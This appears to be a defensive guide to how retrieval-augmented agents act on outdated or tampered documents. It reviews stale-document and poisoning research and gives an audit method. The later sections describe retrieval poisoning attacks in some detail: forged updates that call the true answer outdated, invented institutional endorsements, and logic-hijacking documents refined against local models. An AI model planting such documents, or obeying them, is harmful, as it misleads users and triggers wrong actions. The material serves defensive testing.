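# Securing AI agents that retrieve documents from stores without version control

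## How an agent comes to act on the wrong version of a document

A retrieval-augmented agent is an AI model that searches a document store, reads the results, and then answers a question or takes an action with software tools. Organisations build agents this way because a model's training stops at some date and usually didn't cover their internal documents, such as policies, manuals and runbooks (step-by-step instructions for operating a system). The underlying technique, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), fetches relevant passages when someone asks a question and adds them to the model's input.

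Retrieval works as long as the retrieved passages are still correct, and many stores don't ensure that. An unversioned store, as shared drives and folders of exported PDFs often are, does not reliably record which version of a document is current, what came before it and who changed it. An agent that searches such a store can retrieve a superseded or tampered document that looks like any other search result. A superseded document is a genuine one that a later document has replaced or that its owner has withdrawn. A tampered document is one that somebody altered or planted without the authority to change its content.

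Version 1 of a software company's deployment policy might let a release go to production once one reviewer has approved it. After a bad release, the company writes version 2, which requires two reviewers. Somebody saves version 2 as a new file without removing version 1, and an overnight job adds the new file to the search index. A week later, an engineer asks the company's release agent, which can push releases to production, to approve a release that only one reviewer has approved. The agent should refuse under version 2, but whether it does depends largely on which version the search returns.

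### From the file to the action

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from document to answer into six stages: the sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval, assembly of the prompt, generation, and the final response. Most of the version information is lost in the first two stages, long before the model receives any text.

Much of that information is outside the document's text, in the file name, the folder, the wiki's revision log, or the email in which the head of engineering approved the change. The indexing job copies only the text. It then cuts the text into chunks, because search works better on short passages and a prompt has limited room. A common chunk size is 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a ten-page policy becomes about a dozen chunks. If the policy opens with a line giving its version and date,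 that line will be in the first chunk. The sentence about reviewers may be in the fourth, which is then stored and retrieved without the version line.

An embedding model next converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Xu (2026), in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, points out that an ordinary embedding doesn't record when it was made, how far to trust its source or which other embeddings depend on it. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard index for storing embeddings as a table that links an embedding and a chunk identifier to a piece of text, with no author and no place in a sequence of versions. When a document changes, the usual pipeline embeds it again and either overwrites the old chunks or compares identifiers to catch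 duplicates. Neither method helps the release agent, because version 2 arrived as a new file with new identifiers. The index now holds both policies.

Then comes the search. The pipeline turns the agent's question into an embedding q, scores every chunk x by cosine similarity,

sim(q, x) = (q · x) / (‖q‖ ‖x‖),

and returns the k chunks with the highest scores, typically somewhere between three and fifteen. Nothing in the formula refers to approval, dates or replacement. It also cannot separate two nearly identical texts. Scale all embeddings to length one, and the gap between the scores of the new chunk x₂ and the old chunk x₁ is q · (x₂ − x₁), which can never exceed the length of x₂ − x₁. Changing "one reviewer" to "two reviewers" in a long paragraph will usually move the embedding only a little, so the two chunks score almost the same whatever the question. The small gap that remains reflects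 wording. An engineer who asks whether one reviewer's approval is enough has, if anything, phrased the question in the language of the old policy.

Xu gives the example of a policy amended from 30 days to 60, where both versions score almost the same against the question. On Xu's synthetic benchmark of versioned policies (258 embeddings and 138 queries), plain cosine search ranked the right passage first for only 31% of the held-out queries and led to a stale answer for 35%.

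Naming the version in the question does not fix the search either. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) tested a question about a setting called "bias" in one component of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The question named version 2.0, which lacks the setting. Standard retrieval ranked the 2.0 page last of seven, because the later pages, from version 2.1 onward, all document the setting. The paper describes similarity as "effectively version-invariant". Differences between versions can also be very small. In the paper's collection, two successive versions of one schedule to the UK's Localism Act 2011 run to about 105 kilobytes each, and the enacted text differs in a single paragraph. That is an extreme case, since the median pair of neighbouring versions differs in about a fifth of its lines, but a change from one reviewer to two is this kind of small change.

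Stuhlmann and colleagues tested plain retrieval with four language models. It answered between 34% and 58% of their 869 software questions correctly, and between 21% and 26% of their 547 legal questions. They wrote the questions to probe version handling, so these figures don't estimate the error rate in everyday use. The gain from tracking versions is more informative. With the same embedding model, accuracy on the software questions rose by 21 to 47 points when the index recorded each chunk's document and version and the search covered only the version in question.

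Sorting the results by date can put an older version ahead of a newer one. Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day, and the documentation for 3.6.15 is more recent than that for 3.8.10. In the running example, if an employee corrects a typo in version 1 or moves the file to a new drive, it may get a later timestamp than version 2.

Large indexes can also return different documents for the same query, because they use approximate search, which is faster but less exact. Sulpovar and colleagues ran 50 queries 20 times each over 1,060 synthetic documents, and for 40 of the queries the returned set varied between runs. To provoke this variation, they set the search effort low and rebuilt the index in shuffled order between batches, so a well-tuned index should vary less. Still, a release agent that retrieved version 2 during testing may retrieve version 1 after the next rebuild.

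The software now pastes the retrieved chunks into the prompt. If they come only from version 1, the model can't tell from the prompt that version 2 exists. If they come from both versions, the model sees two contradictory rules with no label on either. Models rely heavily on retrieved text. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger found in *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) that a single outdated document can overturn an answer that a model gets right unaided. A company's internal policy was probably never in the training data, so the release agent, unlike the models in that study, has no knowledge of its own to check the old text against.

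Finally the agent calls its tool and the release goes out. The deployment log will show the approval but probably not which text the agent relied on, since a standard pipeline doesn't record which version of a document an output was based on. Sulpovar and colleagues describe a hypothetical procurement agent that approves a vendor under an archived risk threshold. When an auditor questions the decision six months later, nobody can establish which version of the policy the agent used.

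### What version control would supply

Version control attaches to a text the facts that the pipeline strips away. For the release agent these would be:

- Identity: each chunk points to one document and one version, so "deployment policy, version 1" stays attached to the sentence about reviewers wherever that sentence goes.
- Order: the store records that version 2 follows version 1.
- Status: each version carries a mark such as draft, in force or withdrawn. The newest version is not always the valid one. A version 3 may exist as a draft, or version 2 may take effect only next month.
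- Integrity: anyone can check whether the text has changed since its approval.
- History: the store keeps who wrote and approved each version (its provenance) and which version an agent read on a given day.

Often no document states the order of the versions. Stuhlmann and colleagues point out that a fact such as "added in version 3.13" describes the boundary between two texts and may appear in neither, in which case a search of those texts cannot return it. They tested a variant of their system that labelled every chunk with its version but stored no record of the changes between versions. When it failed on questions about changes in the software documentation, about 88% of the failures were confident wrong answers rather than admissions of ignorance. The release agent is in a similar position if nobody wrote "this replaces version 1" into the new deployment policy, because it may have both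 rules but not the information it needs to choose between them.

Git, the standard version control tool for source code, tracks the identity, order and history of versions, but Sulpovar and colleagues observe that it does not model approval status. A team that keeps its policies in Git therefore still has to decide where to record which version is in force. They also argue that standard RAG does not provide provenance, version identity or integrity as part of the retrieval method, but concede that production systems can add them. Many vector databases can store such information as tags beside each chunk, but only if somebody recorded it in the first place.

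### The old text is still there

The release agent can come to act on the wrong version of the policy in four ways: the old policy remains in the index, an outsider gets a text indexed, a contributor edits the policy page, or an insider with publishing rights changes the figure.

The old text can remain without anyone intending harm. An indexing job will keep version 1 indefinitely if it never removes files or if it crawls an archive folder. Deleting the source file may not be enough, because derived copies survive it. A derived copy is anything made from a source document and kept separately, such as a chunk, an index entry, a cached answer or an agent's memory.

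Sulpovar and colleagues reproduced the problem by leaving archived versions of six documents in a keyword index. They asked, among other things, which error format the organisation's APIs use. The search returned the archived standard, and the model confidently described the retired format. The system still passed 93% of their 30 questions with this index, against 90% with the same kind of index without the archived files. The test therefore shows how an agent can come to use an outdated document, but not how often this causes harm.

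Amazon's retail business provided a real case in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), a Fortune article, cites a Financial Times count of four high-severity incidents on the retail website in one week. In one, shoppers could not reach checkout, account information or prices for six hours. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), also in Fortune, cites more than 22,000 user reports of an outage with the same symptoms. In a public statement, Amazon traced one of the incidents to an engineer who followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

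Nobody disputes that incident, but there is disagreement about how many of the others involved AI. According to the Financial Times, an internal document prepared for a meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter, but the reference disappeared before the meeting. Roytburg notes that the newspaper had seen both versions. Amazon replies that only one incident involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that its cloud business, AWS, had no part in any of them.

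The two sides also disagree about the response. Rogelberg cites the Financial Times for a new rule that junior and mid-level engineers need a senior colleague's sign-off on AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies that the rule exists. In internal documents that CNBC obtained, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, conceded that best practices and safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical systems. The two accounts may be closer than they sound, because The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes extra approvals for engineers who work on the affected systems, which could apply whether or not they use AI.

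The wiki incident offers limited evidence about the security of agents, because an engineer carried out the outdated advice, not an agent. It is still instructive, because the engineer could have checked the page and the error reached the production system anyway. The release agent acts without a person who could make that check. Amazon maintains that the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems let a user's error spread further than it should have. That may well explain the size of the outage, but not where the bad advice came from.

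In its statement, Amazon also did not say whether a newer page existed. If one did, a search restricted to current pages might have prevented the mistake. If nobody had ever updated the page, only a review or expiry date would have shown that it was out of date. Neither Amazon nor Fortune identifies which outage began with the wiki. The Safety Mag reports about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders for an outage on 2 March, but the wiki may not have caused those losses.

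### Somebody adds or changes a text

Poisoning means placing or altering content so that a system that retrieves it gives a wrong answer or takes a wrong action. An outsider can do this without access to the model or the user's conversation, as long as they can get a text into the index. PoisonedRAG, one of the best-known attacks, plants passages that are easy to retrieve and worded to steer the answer. The release agent's index might include support tickets, supplier manuals or public web pages, and any of these could contain a page headed "Deployment policy, version 3" that goes back to requiring a single reviewer. An unversioned store has no list of genuine versions to check such a forged update against.

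Researchers have studied attacks on the document store far more than defences for it. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 study attacks that act on the store before retrieval, while four of the 56 defence papers place their main control there. These counts don't show how often such attacks happen, but a defender who wants to protect the store itself will find less published work to draw on than one who wants to filter search results.

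Ordinary contributors can introduce a wrong version with the access they already have. On many wikis, far more people can edit the deployment policy than have the authority to change it. One of them may turn two reviewers into one or add an exception for urgent fixes, either maliciously or because they honestly believe this is how the team works. The overnight job then indexes the edit like any other. Sulpovar and colleagues propose ContextNest, an open specification for versioned document stores, which has a mode in which somebody other than the author must approve each version before agents can use it. By default, however, that mode is off and new documents count as approved on creation, so a team that installs such a tool and keeps the defaults is still exposed to these edits.

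The hardest case is an insider with valid credentials, or a thief who has stolen them, who changes the number of reviewers from two to one and publishes the result through the normal procedure. The new version has a number, an approval and an intact fingerprint, and it meets every item on the version-control list. Sulpovar and colleagues say that their design provides evidence of tampering but does not stop an authorised writer, or a reviewer who approves misinformation. Signatures and hash chains (histories in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before) can establish who published a text and whether it has changed since, but not whether the number of reviewers it gives is correct.

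An administrator of the index can rewrite the stored chunk without editing the policy page. The page then still requires two reviewers, but the agent reads that only one is required. In a standard index, the change leaves no detectable trace.

In practice, these routes differ in the write access each one needs, and a defender can draw up an inventory from that before choosing controls.

| Route | What happens to the deployment policy | Write access needed | What to list |
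|---|---|---|---|
| Old text remains | Version 1 stays in the index beside version 2 | None | Every folder, archive, wiki and cache that feeds the agent, and whether deletion at the source removes the chunks |
| Outsider | A forged version 3 arrives from outside | Any channel that the indexing job reads automatically | Tickets, inbound mail, uploads, web pages and supplier documents in the index |
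| Contributor | An edit turns two reviewers into one | Ordinary editing rights on the page | Everyone who can edit, and whether edits reach the index without approval |
| Insider | An approved new version carries the wrong figure, or a stored chunk changes directly | Publishing rights, or write access to the index | Approvers, index administrators and service accounts |

Caches belong in the first row because an attacker who cannot write to the store can still get an old copy delivered to the agent. Sulpovar and colleagues describe such an attacker, who might exploit a misconfigured cache or intercept a connection between two stores. Service accounts are easy to overlook because no person logs in with them day to day. The indexing job's account should be near the top of the list, since whoever controls it can rewrite any passage the agent will retrieve.

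## Measuring what an outdated document does to the answer

An inventory of folders, caches and editing rights shows how old text can reach an agent, but not what the agent does with it. A model that already knows the current rule might ignore a withdrawn one, or it might follow the withdrawn rule and get wrong a question it would have answered correctly with no documents. Ahmed and colleagues call this second outcome stale-document poisoning. It requires no attacker, only a genuine document that has gone out of date. Their September 2026 study is a good template for testing a system because it separates the errors an old document causes from those the model would have made anyway.

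### Asking each question with and without the old document

Ahmed and colleagues built their test from 317 reversals, which are questions whose official answer has changed. They took 87 from medicine, 100 from law, 60 from software and programming interfaces, and 70 from platform policy. Each item pairs a question with its current answer, its previous answer and an official source. An equivalent item for the release agent would ask how many reviewers must approve a production release, with "two" as the current answer and "one" as the previous answer.

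Each model first answers the questions without any documents. The researchers drop the ones it gets wrong, put one outdated document into the prompt for the rest, and ask again. If E is the set of questions that the model answered correctly without retrieval, then

poisoning rate = (questions in E that it gets wrong with the old document) / (all questions in E).

Without this restriction, the test would count gaps in the model's knowledge as errors caused by the document. The restriction also gives each model its own denominator, so the counts matter as much as the percentages. An unclear answer counts as wrong. GPT-4o graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 185 of 200 sampled answers.

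Models are less likely to know a rule unaided if it changed recently. All 12 models tested, among them GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.5, did worse on the 87 recent medical reversals than on 33 that were years old, by 10 to 36 percentage points. A model therefore most needs the document store when a rule has just changed, which is also when it is least able to notice that the store is out of date.

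The retrieval tests focused on four open models, two sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and varied the prompt. The neutral version describes the old text only as documentation retrieved from a given year. Another version labels it "most current". The strictest adds an instruction to "follow the dated documentation" when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. Many production prompts contain a similar instruction because their builders want answers from company documents, not from the model's memory.

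| Prompt (medical questions) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral label, no instruction | 30% | 37% |
| "Most current" label, no instruction | 34% | 61% |
| Neutral label, instruction to follow | 66% | 75% |
| "Most current" label, instruction to follow | 66% | 76% |

Even with the neutral prompt, the old document made these models change about a third of their correct answers to wrong ones. Adding the instruction to that prompt made 19 more answers wrong in each model and corrected none. With the instruction in place, the label made no detectable difference. Anyone repeating the test should use the agent's exact production system prompt, since one sentence in it can double the number of correct answers that become wrong.

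GPT-5.5, tested separately, answered 83 medical questions correctly on its own. With the old document in the prompt, it got 74 of them wrong, a poisoning rate of 89% (95% confidence interval 81% to 94%). The prompt most likely told the model to follow the document, which is the study's standard wording for such tests, so the rate is closer to a worst case than to an estimate for neutral retrieval. The medical result also doesn't carry over to other subjects, since the same model lost 12 of 46 correct answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy.

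The four open models show a similar spread. These rates also come from the instructed prompt:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% (39/51) | 62% (34/55) | 35% (17/48) | 54% (20/37) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% (47/55) | 61% (33/54) | 25% (12/48) | 41% (16/39) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% (37/56) | 20% (12/60) | 29% (11/38) | 42% (20/48) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% (58/64) | 35% (26/75) | 17% (7/42) | 41% (21/51) |

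Both extremes, 17% and 91%, come from the same model. The larger model of each family did worse than the smaller one in medicine but better in software. A security team can't use this table to predict the rate for its own runbooks. With the neutral prompt, the two small models lost between 15% and 44% of their correct answers outside medicine.

Ahmed and colleagues also gave six Qwen and Llama models the current medical document instead of the old one. The models corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had got wrong without a document, and none of their correct answers became wrong. The models use current documents well, but they use old ones nearly as readily. A common acceptance test for a retrieval system checks that the agent picks up a new document, so an agent that follows whatever it retrieves will pass easily.

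### Changing only the date

An agent could in principle work out from a document's date that its advice no longer holds. To test this, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals and showed each model the same old evidence, question and answer options with two different evaluation dates. The evidence was still in force on the earlier date, but a newer rule had replaced it by the later one. A model that accounts for the date should give the old answer for the earlier date and the current answer for the later one.

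The researchers measured how much less often a model gives the old answer once the evidence for it has been replaced. The score is the share of old answers while the evidence was valid minus the share after its replacement. A model that ignores the date scores 0, and one that always switches to the new answer after the replacement scores 1. They ran the test with dates alone, and again with an explicit statement of when the evidence stops applying, written as a sentence or a table.

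| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The low scores in the dates-only column are partly due to incomplete evidence. A policy from 2019 may still be in force, and a human reader with only that policy and a calendar couldn't tell either. Most stores record at most the date a document was written, not the date it was withdrawn. Adding the withdrawal date was enough for the two large models. For the release agent, this suggests attaching a line such as "in force until 3 March" to every chunk of version 1, not only the first. The two small models mostly failed to use such a line, so a team that runs a small model can't rely on labels alone.

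Some evidence from inside the large models supports this reading. When the researchers copied the internal activations for the evaluation date from one version of the prompt into the other, the answer shifted accordingly. Copying the activations for the document's own date had almost no effect. The parts of the network that carried the effect also took part in ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers, so the models seem to apply a general comparison skill once they have an end date to compare with.

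Asking a model whether a document is out of date is not a reliable substitute for measuring the document's effect on the answer. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When a separate prompt told it to follow the outdated documents, it still got wrong 35 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly unaided. An audit should therefore score the model's answer or action and give no credit for remarks about the document's age.

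Dates can also do harm if they describe the wrong event. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two revisions of a Wikipedia page, each labelled with its true revision time and a supposed collection date. The experiment then swapped only the collection dates. When the older revision carried the date of the question and the newer one the following day, five open models lost 38 to 51 points of accuracy. Telling the models to ignore the collection date barely helped. Many indexing jobs stamp each chunk with the day they fetched it, and passing that stamp to a model may make it worse at choosing between versions.

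### Ranking newer documents higher

A cheaper idea is to let the search favour recent documents. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker, a step that reorders the search results before the model receives them. It takes the four documents most similar to the question and gives each of them a score:

score = (similarity + recency) / 2 + bonus.

Similarity is the cosine similarity from the ordinary search. Recency is the document's year, rescaled so that the oldest document in the index gets 0 and the newest gets 1. The bonus is 0.1 if the text contains explicit language about replacing another document, and 0 otherwise.

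Suppose version 1 of the deployment policy is the oldest document in the index and version 2 the newest, with similarities of 0.80 and 0.79. Similarity alone ranks version 1 first. With recency included, version 1 scores 0.40 and version 2 scores 0.895. Because the similarities are close, the date almost entirely determines the ranking. If a file migration has swapped the two dates, version 1 scores 0.90 and version 2 only 0.395, and even the bonus for replacement language can't raise version 2 above version 1.

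For each question, the index held one current document and two outdated ones. With correct dates, the re-ranker lowered the rate of poisoned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 points across two models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o, in medicine and law. Three of the four improvements were statistically significant. Without dates, the re-ranker's effect ranged from a gain of 4 points to a loss of about 1, and none of these changes was significant. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document in any of the four domains, which is worse than having no re-ranker. An attacker who can set the date on a forged update can cause the same failure on purpose.

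Even in the best case, Qwen2.5-7B in law, the rate of wrong answers fell only from 64% to 54%. Some of the remaining errors probably have nothing to do with retrieval. The 1,496 recorded decisions correspond to all 187 law and medical questions, so these figures seem to include questions that the model couldn't answer unaided. The rates aren't comparable to the 89% for GPT-5.5.

Reordering also leaves the old text in the prompt. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, stored every version of 468 changing facts, such as which team an athlete plays for, and asked for the current one. Plain embedding search put an outdated version first for 53% of the questions. Sorting the top two results by date raised the share with a current version first from 46% to 93%, but both before and after sorting, the top five results contained an old and a current version for 97% of the questions. One of the two models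 given the results answered less accurately with the sorted list than with the unsorted one.

Murshed also compared two ways of storing the facts that returned the same first result for every question and differed only in the results below it. When the passages carried no dates, accuracy differed between the two stores by 30 points for one reading model and 66 for the other. Checking only the top result would have rated the stores as equal, so an audit should count old text anywhere in what the model receives. Filters that exclude old versions before the search directly reduce the amount of old text the model receives, whereas a re-ranker doesn't.

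### When the current document is there too

In their main test, Ahmed and colleagues gave the model a single outdated document. In an unversioned store, the search will often return the current version as well. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested on a much larger scale whether the model then picks the right one.

The study compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia from June to November 2024, extracted the sentences whose facts had changed, and used a language model to turn each change into a question with a current and an outdated answer. This gave 96,124 questions and a collection of 219,463 documents that includes the historical versions. The study then tested models on a sample of 10,000 questions, using a prompt that gave the current date and the date each document last changed, and asked for the most up-to-date answer. It graded each answer as perfect, missing (the model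 said it was unsure) or harmful (wrong).

The fairest comparison gives the model three passages in both conditions. In one, it gets the current passage and two similar passages that don't answer the question. In the other, an outdated passage replaces one of the two similar passages.

| Model | Without the old passage: right / wrong | With the old passage: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% / 4% | 81% / 14% |
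| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% / 5% | 67% / 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% / 4% | 54% / 20% |
| GPT-4o (1,000 questions) | 93% / 4% | 78% / 15% |

The prompt contained the right answer in every case, with a more recent date than the old passage. That one old passage still made wrong answers at least three times as frequent. This fits the finding that dates alone influence models only slightly.

The order of the passages also affected accuracy, but the better order depended on the model. With only the current and the old passage in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B was right 90% of the time when the current one came first and 75% when it came last. Qwen 2.5 7B did better with the current passage last (70%) than first (42%). A team that tunes the order for one model may have to retune it when switching to another.

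When the models received the outdated passage but not the current one, they did far worse than with no documents. Without retrieval, Qwen 2.5 7B responded that it was unsure on 97% of the questions and gave a wrong answer on 2%. With the outdated passage and one irrelevant one, it was wrong on 71%. This may be the most worrying result in the benchmark for agents that can act, because an agent usually stops when the model responds that it is unsure but not when the model gives a confident wrong answer.

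Ouyang and colleagues also tested an age penalty, which ranks older documents lower. Without it, keyword search returned an outdated document in the top five results for 88% of the questions and a current one for 87%. The penalty cut the outdated share to 50%, but it also cut the current share to 70%, so adding one may keep the agent from retrieving the document it needs.

Ahmed and colleagues count the correct answers a model loses, which assumes the model knew them. The questions in HoH, however, concern changes from the second half of 2024, after the Llama models' training data ends, and Llama 3.1 70B got only 9% right without retrieval. HoH therefore shows what happens to a model that depends on the store for its knowledge. An agent that works from internal policies also depends on the store, so the HoH design is the better guide for it.

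### Limits of the published figures

Ahmed and colleagues use real reversals, but the model reads a constructed one-line statement of the old recommendation with a year attached. A real policy runs to pages, with headings, exceptions and perhaps a notice of withdrawal in the first paragraph, which could make the old rule easier to spot or easier to miss. HoH uses real text, but its old passages are mostly earlier versions of the same article. Ouyang and colleagues list this as a weakness because outdated information on the web comes from many sources and varies more. The similarity between old and new passages is fairly realistic for a shared drive with three versions of one policy.

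A bigger problem is that, apart from the GPT-5.5 test, most of the figures come from open models of 2024. Newer models can be much better at choosing between versions. When Oh and colleagues ran their swap of collection dates on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, accuracy on 128 Wikipedia pages fell by at most 2.3 points, which they couldn't distinguish from no effect. But the prompt in that test always included the newer revision with its true revision time, so the result is weak evidence of what these models do when the search returns only the old text. A more capable model may doubt an outdated medical guideline because it knows the field, but that knowledge doesn't help with an internal policy.

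None of these studies measures how often real stores return old text. Murshed's 53% and the retrieval figures in HoH come from collections in which the researchers had placed an outdated version for every question. The rate might be close to zero in a well-kept store and as high as in these test collections in a neglected one. Finding the rate for a particular store requires sampling it.

### A worked audit of 100 questions

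A team can estimate how often its search returns old text, and how often the agent then follows it, in three steps:

1. Ask the owners of the documents for a list of everything they have replaced in the past two years. Draw 100 entries at random and write one question for each, such as how many reviewers a release needs. The owner writes down the current answer and the old one.
2. Paste only the current version into the prompt and ask the agent. Use the production system prompt, but replace the tools with dummies that record the agent's calls. Keep the questions that it answers correctly. This takes the place of the test without documents, because the model can't know an internal policy unaided.
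3. Ask all 100 questions again through the live search. Save the passages it returns and note whether they contain the current text, the old text or both. Record whether the agent gives the current answer, the old answer, another answer or none.

A few control questions will catch an agent that passes the test by rejecting every old document. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) offers a useful pattern, built from 48 replacements among the internet's technical standards. Besides questions about a replaced document, it includes questions about what applied on a date before the replacement, when the old document was the right one to cite. It also includes older documents still in force, which a newer document amended but did not replace.

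They also asked language models to detect citations of replaced documents, and on 24 of these they supplied a record that wrongly listed the document as in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 from the texts alone but only one when shown the faulty record, and GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9. An unversioned store has this kind of record, so the marker should compare answers with what the owner wrote and ignore the store's status field.

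Suppose the audit gives these invented results:

| What the team counts | Result | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old text anywhere in the retrieved passages | 38 of 100 | 38% | 29% to 48% |
| Old text without the current text | 9 of 100 | 9% | 5% to 16% |
| Correct in step 2, but old answer in step 3 | 12 of 90 | 13% | 8% to 22% |

The textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is a poor choice for a sample this small. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against that with fewer than a few hundred data points. It also shrinks to zero width if the agent never fails, as *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out, and would make a clean result look certain. Both papers give the Wilson interval as an alternative:

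[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%.

For 12 old answers among 90 questions, p is 0.133 and z²/2n is 0.021. The part after the ± sign is 0.073 and the divisor is 1.043. The limits are therefore (0.155 − 0.073)/1.043 and (0.155 + 0.073)/1.043, or about 8% and 22%. If the team decided beforehand to accept old answers on at most 5% of such questions, the store fails that test because the whole interval is above 5%.

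If none of the 90 questions had produced an old answer, the upper limit on the share of old answers would still be z²/(n + z²), or 4.1%. The team would need 381 questions with no old answers to bring that limit down to 1%. A hundred questions are enough to estimate any of these shares to within about 10 percentage points, which is usually sufficient for a first audit. Asking each of them five times shows whether the answers are stable, but the sample size is still 100.

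The table's rows also help locate the fault. If eight of the 12 old answers came from searches that returned only the old version, the team should first find out why the current one is missing from the index or ranks so low. If most came from searches that returned both versions, the current text is reaching the model, and the team should either label the old text with its end date or remove it.

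The 13% applies only to questions about documents that have changed, not to all of the agent's work. If one task in ten in the logs involves such a document, roughly 1.3% of tasks would get the old rule. The owners' list will omit replacements that nobody remembers, and the audit doesn't cover old text that arrives by other routes, such as a replayed tool result. Rebuilding the index can change what the search returns, so the team should keep the questions and run them again after each rebuild.

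## Testing the agent against planted documents and forged updates

An audit built from replaced documents measures only accidental errors. An attacker can write a document's text, choose its date and target one question, so a store that passes the audit may still fail against a planted document. A team can test for this by adding false documents to a copy of the store and counting how often the agent acts on them. The most important ones to include are forged updates, which are false documents presented as newer versions of true ones, because they exploit the missing version history.

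### Getting into the prompt and changing the answer

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions for a planted text. Under the retrieval condition, the search must rank the text among the k results that go into the prompt. Under the generation condition, the model must then give the attacker's answer. The attack success rate is therefore roughly a product:

success rate = P(search returns the text) × P(model gives the attacker's answer, once the search has returned it).

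PoisonedRAG builds each planted text from two parts. The first resembles the question, so their embeddings are close and the search is likely to return the text. The second carries the false claim. The attacker can use the question itself as the first part, which requires no access to the search software.

Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a standard test set with a store of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, and planted five texts in the store for each question. Google's PaLM 2 model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of them. On two other test sets, HotpotQA (5.2 million Wikipedia passages) and MS MARCO (8.8 million web passages), the rates were 99% and 91%. On NQ, texts that met only one condition succeeded less often. Texts that only repeated the question took all five places in the prompt but succeeded for 3% of the questions. False claims without the question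 took about half the places and succeeded for 69%.

Researchers still use these figures as the baseline, but the model in those tests rarely received a genuine passage. The system retrieved five passages per question, and on NQ 96% of them were planted. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests the same attack with only one planted text per question. The attack's success rate on NQ was then between 52% and 69% across four models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.

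### What a single document can do

Zhang and colleagues then built CorruptRAG, an early, rather crude forged update. The attacker plants one text that labels the correct answer as outdated and asserts that the latest data support a different one. On the same four models, the attack succeeded for 85% to 97% of the NQ questions. Retrieving 30 passages instead of five made little difference. A defence that gives the model more correct text cut the success rate of the single-text version of PoisonedRAG from 69% to 14%, but that of CorruptRAG only from 97% to 80%. The planted text already explains why the other passages disagree with it, so adding more of them doesn't help much.

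Filters that look for malicious instructions do little to stop CorruptRAG attacks. A detector based on a language model caught 95% of attacks that openly ordered the target model to give a certain answer, but only 10% of CorruptRAG attacks, and it wrongly flagged 20% of clean inputs.

In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) added signals of authority to the planted document. Their attack, AuthChain, uses one document that covers every element of the question and includes an invented endorsement from a suitable institution, with a recent date. Across six models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3, the attack succeeded on average for 87% of HotpotQA questions, 82% of MS MARCO questions and 78% of NQ questions.

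One of their experiments isolates the effect of the endorsement. It uses 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory, and mixes correct documents with ones in which the researchers had replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. When half the documents were correct, GPT-4o gave the wrong answer 18% of the time, and 56% of the time when the false documents carried the endorsement. When three-quarters were correct, those rates were 3% and 46%. The endorsement was only more text, and the system had no means of checking it. In the release agent's store, a line claiming that the head of engineering had approved the change could have the same effect.

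### Conceding the truth and announcing a change

A more careful forger accepts the true answer as the established record and then reports a correction to it, such as an archival find or a committee's revision. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) presents this attack. One test question asked how many episodes a television season had. The planted document gave the accepted count, 23, and then cited a dated production record for 24, and the model answered 24.

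The attacker first asks the target system six questions to learn which sources it relies on and which records it can't inspect. The attacker then drafts the document, revising it until models on the attacker's own computers give the false answer, and adds it to the store once. A monitor that looks for repeated suspicious edits would have only one edit to detect.

With Llama 3.1 8B as the target model, logic hijacking succeeded for 82% of the questions on both the full NQ and HotpotQA stores, and for 40% on the full MS MARCO store. A version of CorruptRAG reworded by a language model did better on MS MARCO, at 60%. Across four open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, logic hijacking averaged 60%, the highest average of the attacks compared, with a low of 24%.

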